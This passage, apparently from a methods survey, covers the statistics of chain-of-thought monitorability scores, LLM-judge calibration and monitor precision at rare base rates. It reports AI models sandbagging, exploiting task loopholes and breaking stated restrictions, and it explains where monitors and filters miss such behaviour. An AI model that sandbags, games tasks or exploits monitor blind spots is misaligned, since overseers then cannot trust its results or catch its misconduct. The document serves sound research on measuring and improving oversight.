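| 15 of 30 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The standard deviation of this count is 2.7 answers, so sampling variation alone could produce any row of the table, even with the same hinted responses and the same monitor. The estimated effect is less than one standard error from zero, so Fieller's confidence set for the uncapped ratio would be unbounded. The cap at 1 hides this by turning very large ratios into perfect scores.

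If the true effect is 0.10, the estimate will be zero or negative about a quarter of the time, and the question will drop out. OpenAI's published score averages over the remaining questions. Averaging reduces the noise but cannot correct for this selection.

### A fall in monitorability that was noise

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous capability. In the December 2025 paper, g-mean² on a sandbagging evaluation appeared to fall late in the reinforcement learning run of an OpenAI frontier model. A reader could have concluded that training was teaching the model to hide its sandbagging.

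Guan and colleagues later found that the fall was an artefact. The average effect of the intervention had shrunk towards zero over the same period, so the model was hardly sandbagging any more. The original analysis kept every question with an estimated effect above zero, including those where the estimate was positive only by chance, so the monitor was often looking for sandbagging that had not happened.

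The researchers also read samples from before and after the fall. Late in training, the model was apparently making ordinary mistakes. Many wrong answers came from problems on which the intervention had little effect, and they were often not the wrong answer the prompt had hinted at.

Guan and colleagues simulated a similar situation, in which 10% of questions have a large effect and 90% have none. With 100 questions and 30 samples per condition, about 40 of the 90 unaffected questions would show a positive effect by chance. If the monitor scored 0.8 on the ten affected questions and flagged nothing on those 40, the average over all 50 would be 0.16. The score could therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.16 without any change in how openly the model discusses its sandbagging.

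To avoid reporting unreliable scores, OpenAI left out the score for any dataset where fewer than 10% of the questions had a positive estimated effect. But this rule was unlikely to catch the problem, because nearly half of the questions can have a positive estimate even when the intervention affects none of them.

With a stricter filter, fewer than 10% of questions were valid from about step 600 of the training run onward, so the corrected chart has no score after that point. The correction removes the evidence that the model had started to hide its sandbagging, but it does not show that monitorability stayed high, because too little sandbagging remained to measure it.

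### The winner's curse and the 60/40 split

A Wald filter screens out most chance effects by keeping a question only if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. But if researchers use the same samples to select questions and to score them, they tend to overestimate the effects of the questions they keep. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises because some questions pass the filter only when noise inflates their estimates.

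In the example with a true effect of 0.10, the estimate must reach about 0.27 to pass. That happens about 12% of the time, and the estimates that pass average about 0.31, about three times the true effect. R is then about 0.5 instead of 0.2. If the monitor flags 10% of the hinted answers, its true TPR is 0.5, but it would average about 0.2 among the questions that pass the filter. The winner's curse makes the monitor look worse by exaggerating the effect.

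Guan and colleagues solve this by sample splitting, which they call cross-fitting. They randomly assign 60% of each question's samples to a selection set and 40% to an estimation set, or 18 and 12 samples when there are 30 per condition. A question qualifies if it passes the Wald filter on the selection set. Its score comes only from the estimation set, which is not influenced by a lucky result in the selection set.

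The procedure still discards a question if its effect in the estimation set is zero or negative, which brings back some of the bias. With a true effect of 0.10 and 12 samples per condition, the standard error is 0.20, and the positive estimates average about twice the true effect. This bias is small for strong effects, which almost always give a positive estimate, and the Wald filter keeps mostly questions with strong effects.

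Lewis-Lim and colleagues also use a 60/40 split but require only a positive effect in the selection set. This avoids most of the winner's curse but keeps nearly half of the questions that have no real effect. Their results are less exposed to the problem than the late sandbagging scores were, because the average effects in their experiments ranged from 0.21 to 0.47.

For evaluations without an intervention, such as tests of whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task, researchers can label individual responses and count the positives directly. OpenAI reports no score if there are fewer than three positives. This prevents a division by zero, but an estimate from three cases is still imprecise. If the monitor catches all three, the exact 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from 29% to 100%.

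### A fixed threshold with 1,000 samples

Bürger and colleagues chose larger samples and a minimum effect size. In one of their experiments, a model reads a patient's details and picks one of ten thyroid conditions. The researchers remove one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measure how much less often the model picks the right condition. They also measure the share of cases in which the chain of thought uses that detail in its reasoning when it is present. They divide this share by R and cap the score at 1.

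The score leaves out the true-negative rate because the experiment does not identify responses in which the detail had no influence. Even when the model gives a wrong diagnosis, the detail may have pushed it towards that diagnosis. The paper acknowledges that a model could therefore get a perfect score by listing every detail as influential.

A case receives a score only if its estimated effect is above 0.08. The threshold keeps the denominator away from zero and also excludes small influences. An effect of 0.01 might mean that the detail occasionally changes the answer when the decision is close, and a chain of thought can be useful without mentioning every such influence. Lowering the threshold would therefore change what the score measures as well as its precision.

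The researchers calculated the errors for cases exactly at the threshold, using the least favourable values of p₀ and p₁.

| Samples per condition | Chance that a case with no effect passes | Standard error if the true score is 0.5 | Standard error if the true score is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 0.21 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.018% | 0.082 | 0.033 |

These standard errors assume that the same samples are used to select a case and to estimate its effect. Selection then excludes low estimates of the effect, which would produce very high scores. The published scores use separate batches for selection and estimation, so low estimates from the second batch are not excluded. For a true score of 0.5 with 1,000 samples, the delta method then gives a standard error of about 0.15, nearly twice the value in the table. This affects single cases close to the threshold. The errors the paper reports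 for its averages come from a bootstrap that keeps the batches separate.

The researchers considered using a significance test instead of a fixed threshold but rejected it, because a significant effect can still be too imprecise to divide by. With 1,000 samples per condition, an estimated effect of 0.04 would pass a one-sided test. Its standard error can be as high as 0.022, more than half the estimate, and dividing by the estimate carries that uncertainty into the ratio. For an estimated effect of 0.08, the same standard error is 28% of the estimate.

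OpenAI's filter excludes most false effects, but each score that remains is still rough. With 18 samples per condition, an effect has to reach about 0.33 to pass when hinted answers are neither rare nor very common. If p₁ is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.3, the effect is 0.4 and has a good chance of passing, but the estimation set has only 12 samples per condition, so the standard error there is 0.19. OpenAI can accept this error if it averages over many questions, but a claim about one question or one patient detail needs far more samples.

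Like OpenAI, Bürger and colleagues found a strong downward bias near the threshold when they used the same samples to select and score cases. They therefore drew 1,000 responses per condition for selection and another 1,000 for estimation. The estimated score still has the usual small bias of a ratio and a bias from the cap. If the true score is 1, the cap lowers every overestimate to 1 but leaves underestimates unchanged, so the average is too low.

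The main result is less sensitive to these errors than the formula suggests. For Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses on average, and a note that doctors had queried the patient's thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never used either detail in its reasoning, so both numerators are close to zero and the scores stay close to zero for any plausible value of R. Two other details, from different tasks, had scores below 1 that were not statistically significant, and the uncertainty does affect the conclusion for those.

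The paper also uses bootstrap resampling to estimate how often a repeat of the study would produce no score. Each resample draws new cases and responses and applies the threshold again, so different cases can qualify each time. If too few qualify, that resample has no score. The paper reports a score only if more than five cases qualify and at least 90% of the resamples produce a score. The 90% rule is useful because the standard error is calculated only from resamples with a score, so it doesn't reflect how often resamples fail to produce one.

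### When too few responses are negative

A very strong intervention can also make the denominator of the true-negative rate small. Duzan and Stickland tested whether irrelevant remarks affected the choices of seven models, including which software library they used in a coding task. When the user explicitly asked the model to act on the remark, about 99% of choices in the coding task changed, which left only 15 responses for calculating TNR₁.

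The monitor flagged all 15, so TNR₁ was zero and g-mean² would also have been zero, even though the monitor caught 94.3% of the changed choices. Duzan and Stickland gave a 95% interval of 0 to 20.4% for TNR₁ and withheld the score. They noted that the score would be 0.82 if they used the true-negative rate from the version where the remark was a casual aside.

The 15 responses do not measure ordinary false alarms, which is a better reason to withhold this result than the sample size. The model had received an instruction and often discussed it in its chain of thought, and the monitor counts such discussion as influence even if the model did not follow the instruction. More responses of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not fix this problem. Sample size alone is a weak reason. If the responses are independent, 15 are enough to make a score of 0.82 implausible, because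 even a TNR₁ of 20.4% would give a score of only 0.42.

The true-negative rate also changed the comparison in a test where models rated essays, job candidates, patients and poems. The monitor detected 57.4% of the significant shifts in ratings when the remark was an aside and 68.5% when it was an instruction. But g-mean² was almost the same, at 0.486 and 0.496, because the monitor also raised more false alarms when the remark was an instruction.

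Duzan and Stickland compare their scores with OpenAI's reported values of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but they do not divide the detection rate by R. In their test of everyday choices, the monitor detected 16.2% of changes after an aside. If, for example, 40% of choices changed with the aside and 10% would have changed without it, R would be 0.75 and the adjusted rate would be 21.6%, still far below OpenAI's values.

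### Scores that disappear as behaviour improves

The studies set different requirements for a score.

| Study | Which cases count | Separate data for selection and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) | Estimated effect above zero; no score if under 10% of questions qualify | No |
| Guan and colleagues (April 2026) | Effect more than 1.96 standard errors above zero; same 10% rule | Yes, 60/40 |
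| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Estimated effect above zero | Yes, 60/40 |
| Bürger and colleagues | Estimated effect above 0.08; more than five cases | Yes, two batches of 1,000 |

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses a different cutoff, dropping cases where the intervention meaningfully changed behaviour in less than 5% of instances. A dataset where the intervention meaningfully changes behaviour on 7% of questions could therefore be included in one paper and excluded from another.

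Developers often want an intervention to stop working, and all of these rules remove the score when it does. A model that learns to ignore misleading hints or stops sandbagging will eventually have no monitorability score. The remaining scores come from models that are easier to influence, or from questions on which the intervention still works. If an average rises after a developer drops the cases with weak effects, the model has not necessarily become easier to monitor.

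An additional requirement can also leave a score undefined. Bürger and colleagues calculate a second score only for answers that the model has less than a 1% chance of reaching without a chain of thought. This score is undefined for Qwen3-8B on ordinary multiple-choice questions with hints, because the model could give the hinted answer without reasoning. They had to use harder tasks with many possible answers to measure it.

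More samples can recover some of the missing scores, but this takes a lot of compute. In the earlier example, a study needs about 380 responses per condition for an 80% chance of finding a true effect of 0.10 significant, and nearly 10,000 for an effect of 0.02. A full set of samples for the thyroid task alone would have required 23 million chains of thought, or roughly 1,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model.

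Bürger and colleagues usually reduced the computation by a factor of two to five by first drawing only 200 responses without each detail and dropping the case if the estimated effect was below 0.03. This check misses up to 9% of cases whose true effect is exactly 0.08, and fewer than 0.1% of those with an effect of 0.15. Even so, the paper's experiments took about 5,000 hours of processor time in total, on models with at most 31 billion parameters.

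When a score is missing, evaluators can still publish the estimated effect and the share of qualifying questions, which show whether the behaviour has become rare. The same data also give a minimum rate of undisclosed influence without dividing by the effect. The hint caused at least TE of all responses, and the monitor flagged p₁ × f of all responses, so at least TE − p₁ × f were both caused by the hint and unflagged. In the example with 30 samples, this is 0.10 − 0.067, or 3.3% of responses. The standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the estimate is hardly informative at this sample size. Unlike the error of the ratio, however, this error does not grow as the effect approaches zero.

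## Calibration studies: correcting rates for an imperfect judge

Most of the rates in the benchmark studies count labels from a judge, and the judge's mistakes shift a rate even when its denominator is large and fixed. Suppose that a share θ of a model's responses are truly harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so the expected share of flagged responses is

p = TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ).

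Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can have different measured attack success rates. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected ASR is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge errs equally often on both, but most of its errors are missed successes on the first system and false alarms on the second.

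Judges treat models differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Attacks that add meaningless text to a prompt may also produce garbled answers that judges count as successes.

False positives distort the observed rate most when harm is rare. If 1% of responses are harmful and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the observed rate is 2.9%. If only 0.1% are harmful, the observed rate is 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the relative error from false positives grows roughly as the false positive rate divided by the base rate, while the relative error from missed cases stays constant.

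### Dividing by Youden's J

Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Sensitivity is the TPR and specificity is 1 − FPR, so the denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

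With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, J is 0.7, and an observed rate of 12% becomes (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.7, or about 2.9%. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, J is only 0.1. An observed rate of 46% then becomes 10%, and 48% becomes 30%. In a test of 1,000 responses, sampling gives these observed rates a standard error of about 1.6 points, and dividing by J increases it to about 16 points.

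The estimate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its FPR. For the first judge, an observed rate of 8% becomes an estimate of −2.9%. A model with no harmful responses would get a negative estimate about half the time, because its observed rate varies around the judge's FPR of 10%. Clipping negative estimates to zero removes the impossible values but biases the average upwards. In samples of 500 responses from this model, the clipped estimates would average about 0.8%. The unclipped value is worth publishing too, because an estimate far below zero suggests that the judge's error rates have changed since the researchers measured them.

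*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) limits the corrected rate to between 0 and 1 and reports it as a sensitivity analysis, not as the main result. The benchmark gives AI agents 30 security tasks that they can complete only by breaking a stated restriction, so completing a task proves a violation. This automatic check found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of restricted runs, depending on the model. These rates are lower bounds and need no correction for judge error. The judge only has to label the remaining runs.

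### Calibrating a judge on four failures

Researchers usually estimate a judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. If a model fails 2% of the time, a random set of 200 responses contains about four failures, and the estimate of the judge's sensitivity depends only on those four. If the judge correctly flags three, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 19% to 99%. There is a 2% chance that the set contains no failures, in which case sensitivity can't be estimated at all.

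Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the delta method to show how these errors combine. For n responses with only a judge label, m₁ human-labelled failures and m₀ human-labelled harmless responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.1 and 10,000 judge-labelled responses, the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.1 points when the true rate θ is 2%. Knowing the TPR exactly would reduce this only to 3.0 points, because the formula multiplies the error in the TPR by θ, which is small. Most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, whose standard error is 2.1 points.

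When false positives are very rare, most of the uncertainty comes from having only four failures. With an FPR of 0.1%, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.6 points, and the four failures contribute about 70% of the variance. But 196 harmless responses are too few to establish such a low FPR. Even if the judge flags none of them, the FPR could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, which is almost as high as the failure rate.

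Counting failures in the 200 human labels alone gives a standard error of 1.0 point, a third of the corrected estimate's standard error when the judge's FPR is 10%. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction is more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the calibration set is large, both must exceed about 85% even at the most favourable failure rate, 50%. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity improves precision only when the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%.

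Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 judge-labelled responses and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the judge's raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. However, the human-labelled set had 100 failures and 100 non-failures whatever the true rate, and a random sample of the same size would contain fewer failures if they were rare.

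They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The corrected 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of repeated splits of the data. But none of the seven judges they assessed on this benchmark was accurate enough for the corrected estimates to beat estimates from human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

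### Estimators that do not divide by J

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the judge's overestimate, measured on human-labeled responses, from the judge's observed rate. Suppose that humans find four failures among 200 responses and the judge flags 23 responses, including three of the four failures. The judge's rate is 11.5% and the human rate is 2%, so the judge overestimates the rate by 9.5 points. If the judge flags 11.4% of 10,000 other responses, PPI estimates a failure rate of 1.9%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 1.8%. If it flags 10%, PPI gives 0.5% and Rogan–Gladen gives −0.3%.

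PPI++, a refinement of PPI, starts from the human rate and adds the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets, multiplied by a weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human rate. In the example, the best weight is only about 0.12, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

An influence-function estimator uses the human labels to find the failure rates among responses the judge flagged and those it didn't, here 3 of 23 and 1 of 177. It then applies each rate to the matching group in the full set of responses. Its denominators count flagged and unflagged responses rather than true failures, of which the sample has only four.

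*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically. In large samples, the influence-function estimator, maximum likelihood and PPI++ with the best weight are equally precise, ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. The paper's formulas, with the variance above, give these standard errors for a failure rate of 2%, a TPR of 0.8, 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

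| Estimator | FPR of 10% | FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 points | 0.6 points |
| PPI | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Human labels only | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

If the judge's false positive rate is 10%, even the best estimator gains little from 10,000 judge labels over 200 human ones, but at a rate of 0.1% the judge labels halve the error. These figures come from large-sample formulas, so they are only a rough guide when just four failures are expected.

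Chen and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 responses, of which humans labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the influence-function estimator. The researchers then estimated win rates from three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, using two different judges and human labels for a random tenth of each set. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, the influence-function estimator and maximum likelihood; 0.35 to 0.44 wide for PPI; and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen.

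Each calibration set in that experiment had only 41 to 49 human labels, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The human labels alone give an interval about 0.25 wide under the usual formula for a proportion, so these judges added little or no precision.

A developer who only needs to know whether a failure rate is below a limit α can also avoid dividing by J. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report at that limit, FPR + J·α, and tests whether the observed rate is significantly lower. Fieller's method uses the same approach to check each candidate ratio without dividing.

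The test is hard to pass when the calibration set is small. In the example where the judge flagged 3 of 4 failures and 20 of 196 harmless responses, it would have to flag fewer than about 9.6% of 10,000 responses to certify a failure rate below 5%. But the judge flags about 10% of harmless responses, so even a model that never fails would probably not pass. If the judge had caught all four failures, the formula would treat its sensitivity as known exactly. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one correct and one incorrect judgment to the calibration counts.

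In experiments by Feng and colleagues, every practical method had less power than a test that uses the judge's true error rates. They call this difference the oracle gap. Their own test had less power than PPI variants, but they accept this loss because the test shows how the judge's error rates affect the result, which helps a developer choose a judge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more from few labels by using maximum likelihood with the judge's true and false positive rates constrained to 75% credible intervals calculated from the calibration set. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, and on a dataset of toxic comments. A version that estimated error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly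 when human labels were scarce.

A 9% reduction in squared error is about what 10% more human labels would achieve. The reduction comes with some bias if the constraints are wrong, and Shen and colleagues show that errors in the FPR constraint dominate this bias when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, an error in the FPR matters 49 times as much as an equal error in the TPR.

### Calibration data from another model

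PPI++ performs better than Rogan–Gladen when the human-labelled responses are a random sample of the responses under test, but Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled responses come from a population with a different failure rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on an older model that fails 10% of the time, then applies the correction to a newer one that fails 2% of the time. If the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 on both models, then with unlimited data Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2%, PPI gives 4.4%, and both PPI++ and the influence-function estimator give 7.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

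This advantage depends on the judge making the same errors on both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject knowledge benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the raw labels and 33 points lower after Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration (95% interval: 19 to 49 points lower).

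Using the same calibration for both models could not have corrected the sign of the gap between them. When two models share the same estimated FPR and J, the FPR cancels and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, which has the same sign when J is positive. The published figures imply a divisor of about 0.38, which was the judge's J on Qwen, but its J on Gemma was only 0.09.

Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model gave an estimated gap near zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ estimated a gap of 15 points in the right direction, but its interval excluded the true value.

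Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning against shared calibration, but a small one is not enough to justify it. In mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration still produced a significant gap of 9 points. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.6 on both systems, and sharing one calibration would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. The TPR and FPR should therefore be compared separately.

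Studies often cannot check whether a judge's error rates on the calibration set also hold for the data being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. None of the 164 calibration pairs had two human-written comments, so the paper calls constant judge error "a plausible but untested assumption". Its confidence intervals account for sampling error in sensitivity and specificity, but not for the possibility that both differ for human pairs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that even on a single platform, a correction goes wrong if the calibration set is a convenience sample and the widely viewed posts are harder to judge.

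### A production check that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With an observed rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is zero or negative whatever the FPR, so the correction cannot recover any defects. Because the check flagged nothing, its estimated true and false positive rates are both zero, and so is the estimated J.

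The language model used for scoring wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the shopping cart. But the pass/fail check did not use the notes or the quality scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. Calibrating the notes against human labels might therefore have produced a usable estimate, whereas correcting the pass/fail results could not.

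Human labels have errors too. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. All of these estimators treat the human labels as the truth, so at best they recover the rate the human reviewers would have found.

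## Monitors of rare misbehaviour: precision in tests and in use

A monitor can classify nearly every case correctly and still raise mostly false alarms. If a share π of cases are real misbehaviour, the monitor flags a share π·TPR of all cases correctly and a share (1 − π)·FPR wrongly, so

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and one case in 10,000 is bad. In a million cases, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, a precision of 0.9%. A perfect TPR would raise this to 1.0%, because almost all the alarms come from harmless cases. To reach 50% with a TPR of 90%, the monitor would need an FPR of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless cases.

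A small test cannot show that an FPR is this low. If a monitor flags 90% of bad cases in a test and none of 500 harmless ones, its observed precision is 100%. But by the rule of three, its FPR could be as high as 0.6%, and its precision could then be as low as 1.5% when one case in 10,000 is bad. Showing that precision is at least 50% at that base rate would take about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

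### Low precision and unknown precision

A monitor's precision can be low because misbehaviour is rare, or uncertain because there were few alarms. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,089 alarms and find nine real cases, the 95% interval for precision is 0.4% to 1.7%. Reading more alarms would narrow the interval without making the monitor more useful. A second check on the alarms might raise precision. If it also had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would leave 181 alarms, 81 of them real.

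Suppose a different monitor raises two alarms in a month and both are real. Its observed precision is 100%, but the interval runs from 16% to 100%. This monitor may be excellent, and more alarms would show whether it is.

A monitor that never flags anything has an undefined precision of 0/0, yet it is 99.99% accurate if one case in 10,000 is bad. Scoring its precision as 100% would make it look perfect, and scoring it as 0% would equate it with a monitor whose alarms are all false. The pass/fail check that flagged none of 100 coffee-ordering conversations was such a monitor. An evaluator has to test a monitor like this on cases known to be bad to find out whether it works.

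### Benchmarks with many bad cases

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict, from the earlier steps of an agent's plan, that the plan will end in an unethical act. In one plan, a professor standardises grading and takes the final say over grades. In the hidden last steps, the professor uses that power to raise the grades of chosen students.

About half of the benchmark's plans are unethical, and its main score is F1, so a model that flags every plan gets about 0.67. Gemma3-4B, which flags nearly everything in four of the five subject areas, averages 0.67, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.61.

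*PreAct-Bench* also recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%. Gemma3-4B's precision in those four areas is then 8%, because a monitor that flags everything has a precision equal to the base rate. The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in its overall comparison met both thresholds. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of unethical plans, while Gemma3-27B missed 14% but had a precision of 35%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came closest, with a miss rate of 27% and a precision of 89%, and it met both thresholds in two of the five areas.

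The 8% figure is the approximate share of malicious requests among user queries to chatbots. According to the paper, this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave, and misbehaviour could be much rarer. The published figures imply about 1,000 ethical plans, of which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct wrongly flagged about eight. GPT-5.4 flagged none, but its true FPR could still be as high as 0.3%. The next table applies these rates to other base rates.

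| Base rate | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GPT-5.4, observed | GPT-5.4 if its FPR is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 89% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 49% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 100% | 19% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 100% | 2% |

At 8%, the uncertainty about GPT-5.4's false alarms hardly matters. At 0.01%, the same test result is compatible with a nearly useless monitor.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task. It reports a miss rate (one minus the TPR) and a false-alarm rate (the FPR) for 22 models, but not precision at a realistic base rate. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Requiring monitors to quote evidence reduced misses on explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms.

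Readers can estimate a monitor's precision in use by combining its miss and false-alarm rates with their own base rate. For example, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to detect insecure code, which cut its miss rate from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Its precision would be about 97% if half the cases were insecure, and 0.3% if one in 10,000 were. Even a monitor that flagged none of the 1,505 harmless examples could have a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which would limit its precision to about 5% at the lower base rate.

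The TPR also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. The same fine-tuned model missed 86% of coding examples in which the response exploited a loophole in the task. A precision calculated from its results on insecure code would therefore be far too high for a deployment where most misbehaviour was exploiting loopholes.

### When a guardrail changes the denominator

A predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of an agent's next action, then advises the agent or blocks the action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven prediction models on recorded runs. Because most actions were harmless, a model could miss many of the risky ones and still have fairly high accuracy. The models often missed more when predicting risks several steps ahead.

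In another experiment, agents could choose whether to consult the guardrail. On household tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash changed its action after 100% of consultations, but it consulted the guardrail in only 0.67% of runs, about one in 150. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted it, so its rate of changed actions is undefined and the paper leaves the cell blank.

Making the guardrail compulsory for Terra lowered the share of all runs confirmed as successful and safe from 27.5% to 26.0%, but raised the share among runs with a determinable outcome from 29.4% to 31.6%. Both measures have the same numerator, so the published figures imply that the second rose because its denominator shrank from 93% to 82% of all runs.

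A guardrail can also score well on safety by stopping useful work. Zhao and colleagues reversed the guardrail's predictions in tests with Qwen3.5-27B on office-style tasks, so it treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. The safety score rose from 85 to 90 out of 100, while task completion fell from 82 to 14.

### Scores that do not depend on the base rate

Precision falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer, so some researchers prefer scores based only on TPR and FPR. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues for such scores in forecasting events such as loan defaults. A forecaster has to choose a threshold above which a predicted risk triggers an alarm. As events become rarer, the threshold that maximises accuracy, F1 or similar scores can become so extreme that the system always or never raises an alarm, even if the forecasts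 separate events from non-events just as well.

Nikolopoulos proposes scores whose best threshold stays away from these extremes. The main example is

TPR / (α·FPR + 1 − α),

where α is between 0 and 1 and a higher value penalises false alarms more. In simulations with event rates from 1% down to one in a million, such scores kept thresholds and model rankings stable.

But an operator with few reviewers may need the monitor that this score ranks lower. The next table compares two hypothetical monitors when one case in 10,000 is bad.

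| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.01% |
| Alarms per million cases | 10,089 | 160 |
| Real cases among them | 90 | 60 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 38% |
| Nikolopoulos's score at α = 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.20 |

Monitor A gets the higher score, as it would under g-mean². But if reviewers can read only 200 alarms, they can read all of Monitor B's and find 60 real cases, while a random 200 of Monitor A's would contain about two. Monitor A might do better if it ranked its alarms by how suspicious they are, but reading only the highest-ranked ones amounts to using a stricter threshold, with a different TPR and FPR.

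Nikolopoulos's score can account for limited capacity through α, and it ranks Monitor B higher when α is above about 0.98. Choosing the FPR directly is simpler. When misbehaviour is very rare, almost all alarms are false, so a limit of 200 alarms per million cases means an FPR of about 0.02% whatever the exact base rate. The operator can then compare monitors by their TPR at that FPR, but still needs precision to decide whether the alarms are worth the reviewers' time.

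Nikolopoulos also considers an objection from standard decision theory. If a missed event and a false alarm each have a fixed cost, the best threshold should depend on the base rate π, and rarely raising an alarm may be the right policy. Nikolopoulos replies that in areas such as financial supervision, the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to 1/π as events become rarer, so the expected cost of misses no longer depends on π. This assumption is less plausible for an AI agent that deletes a production database, because a deletion does not do more damage when such deletions are rarer.

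### Claude Code's auto mode

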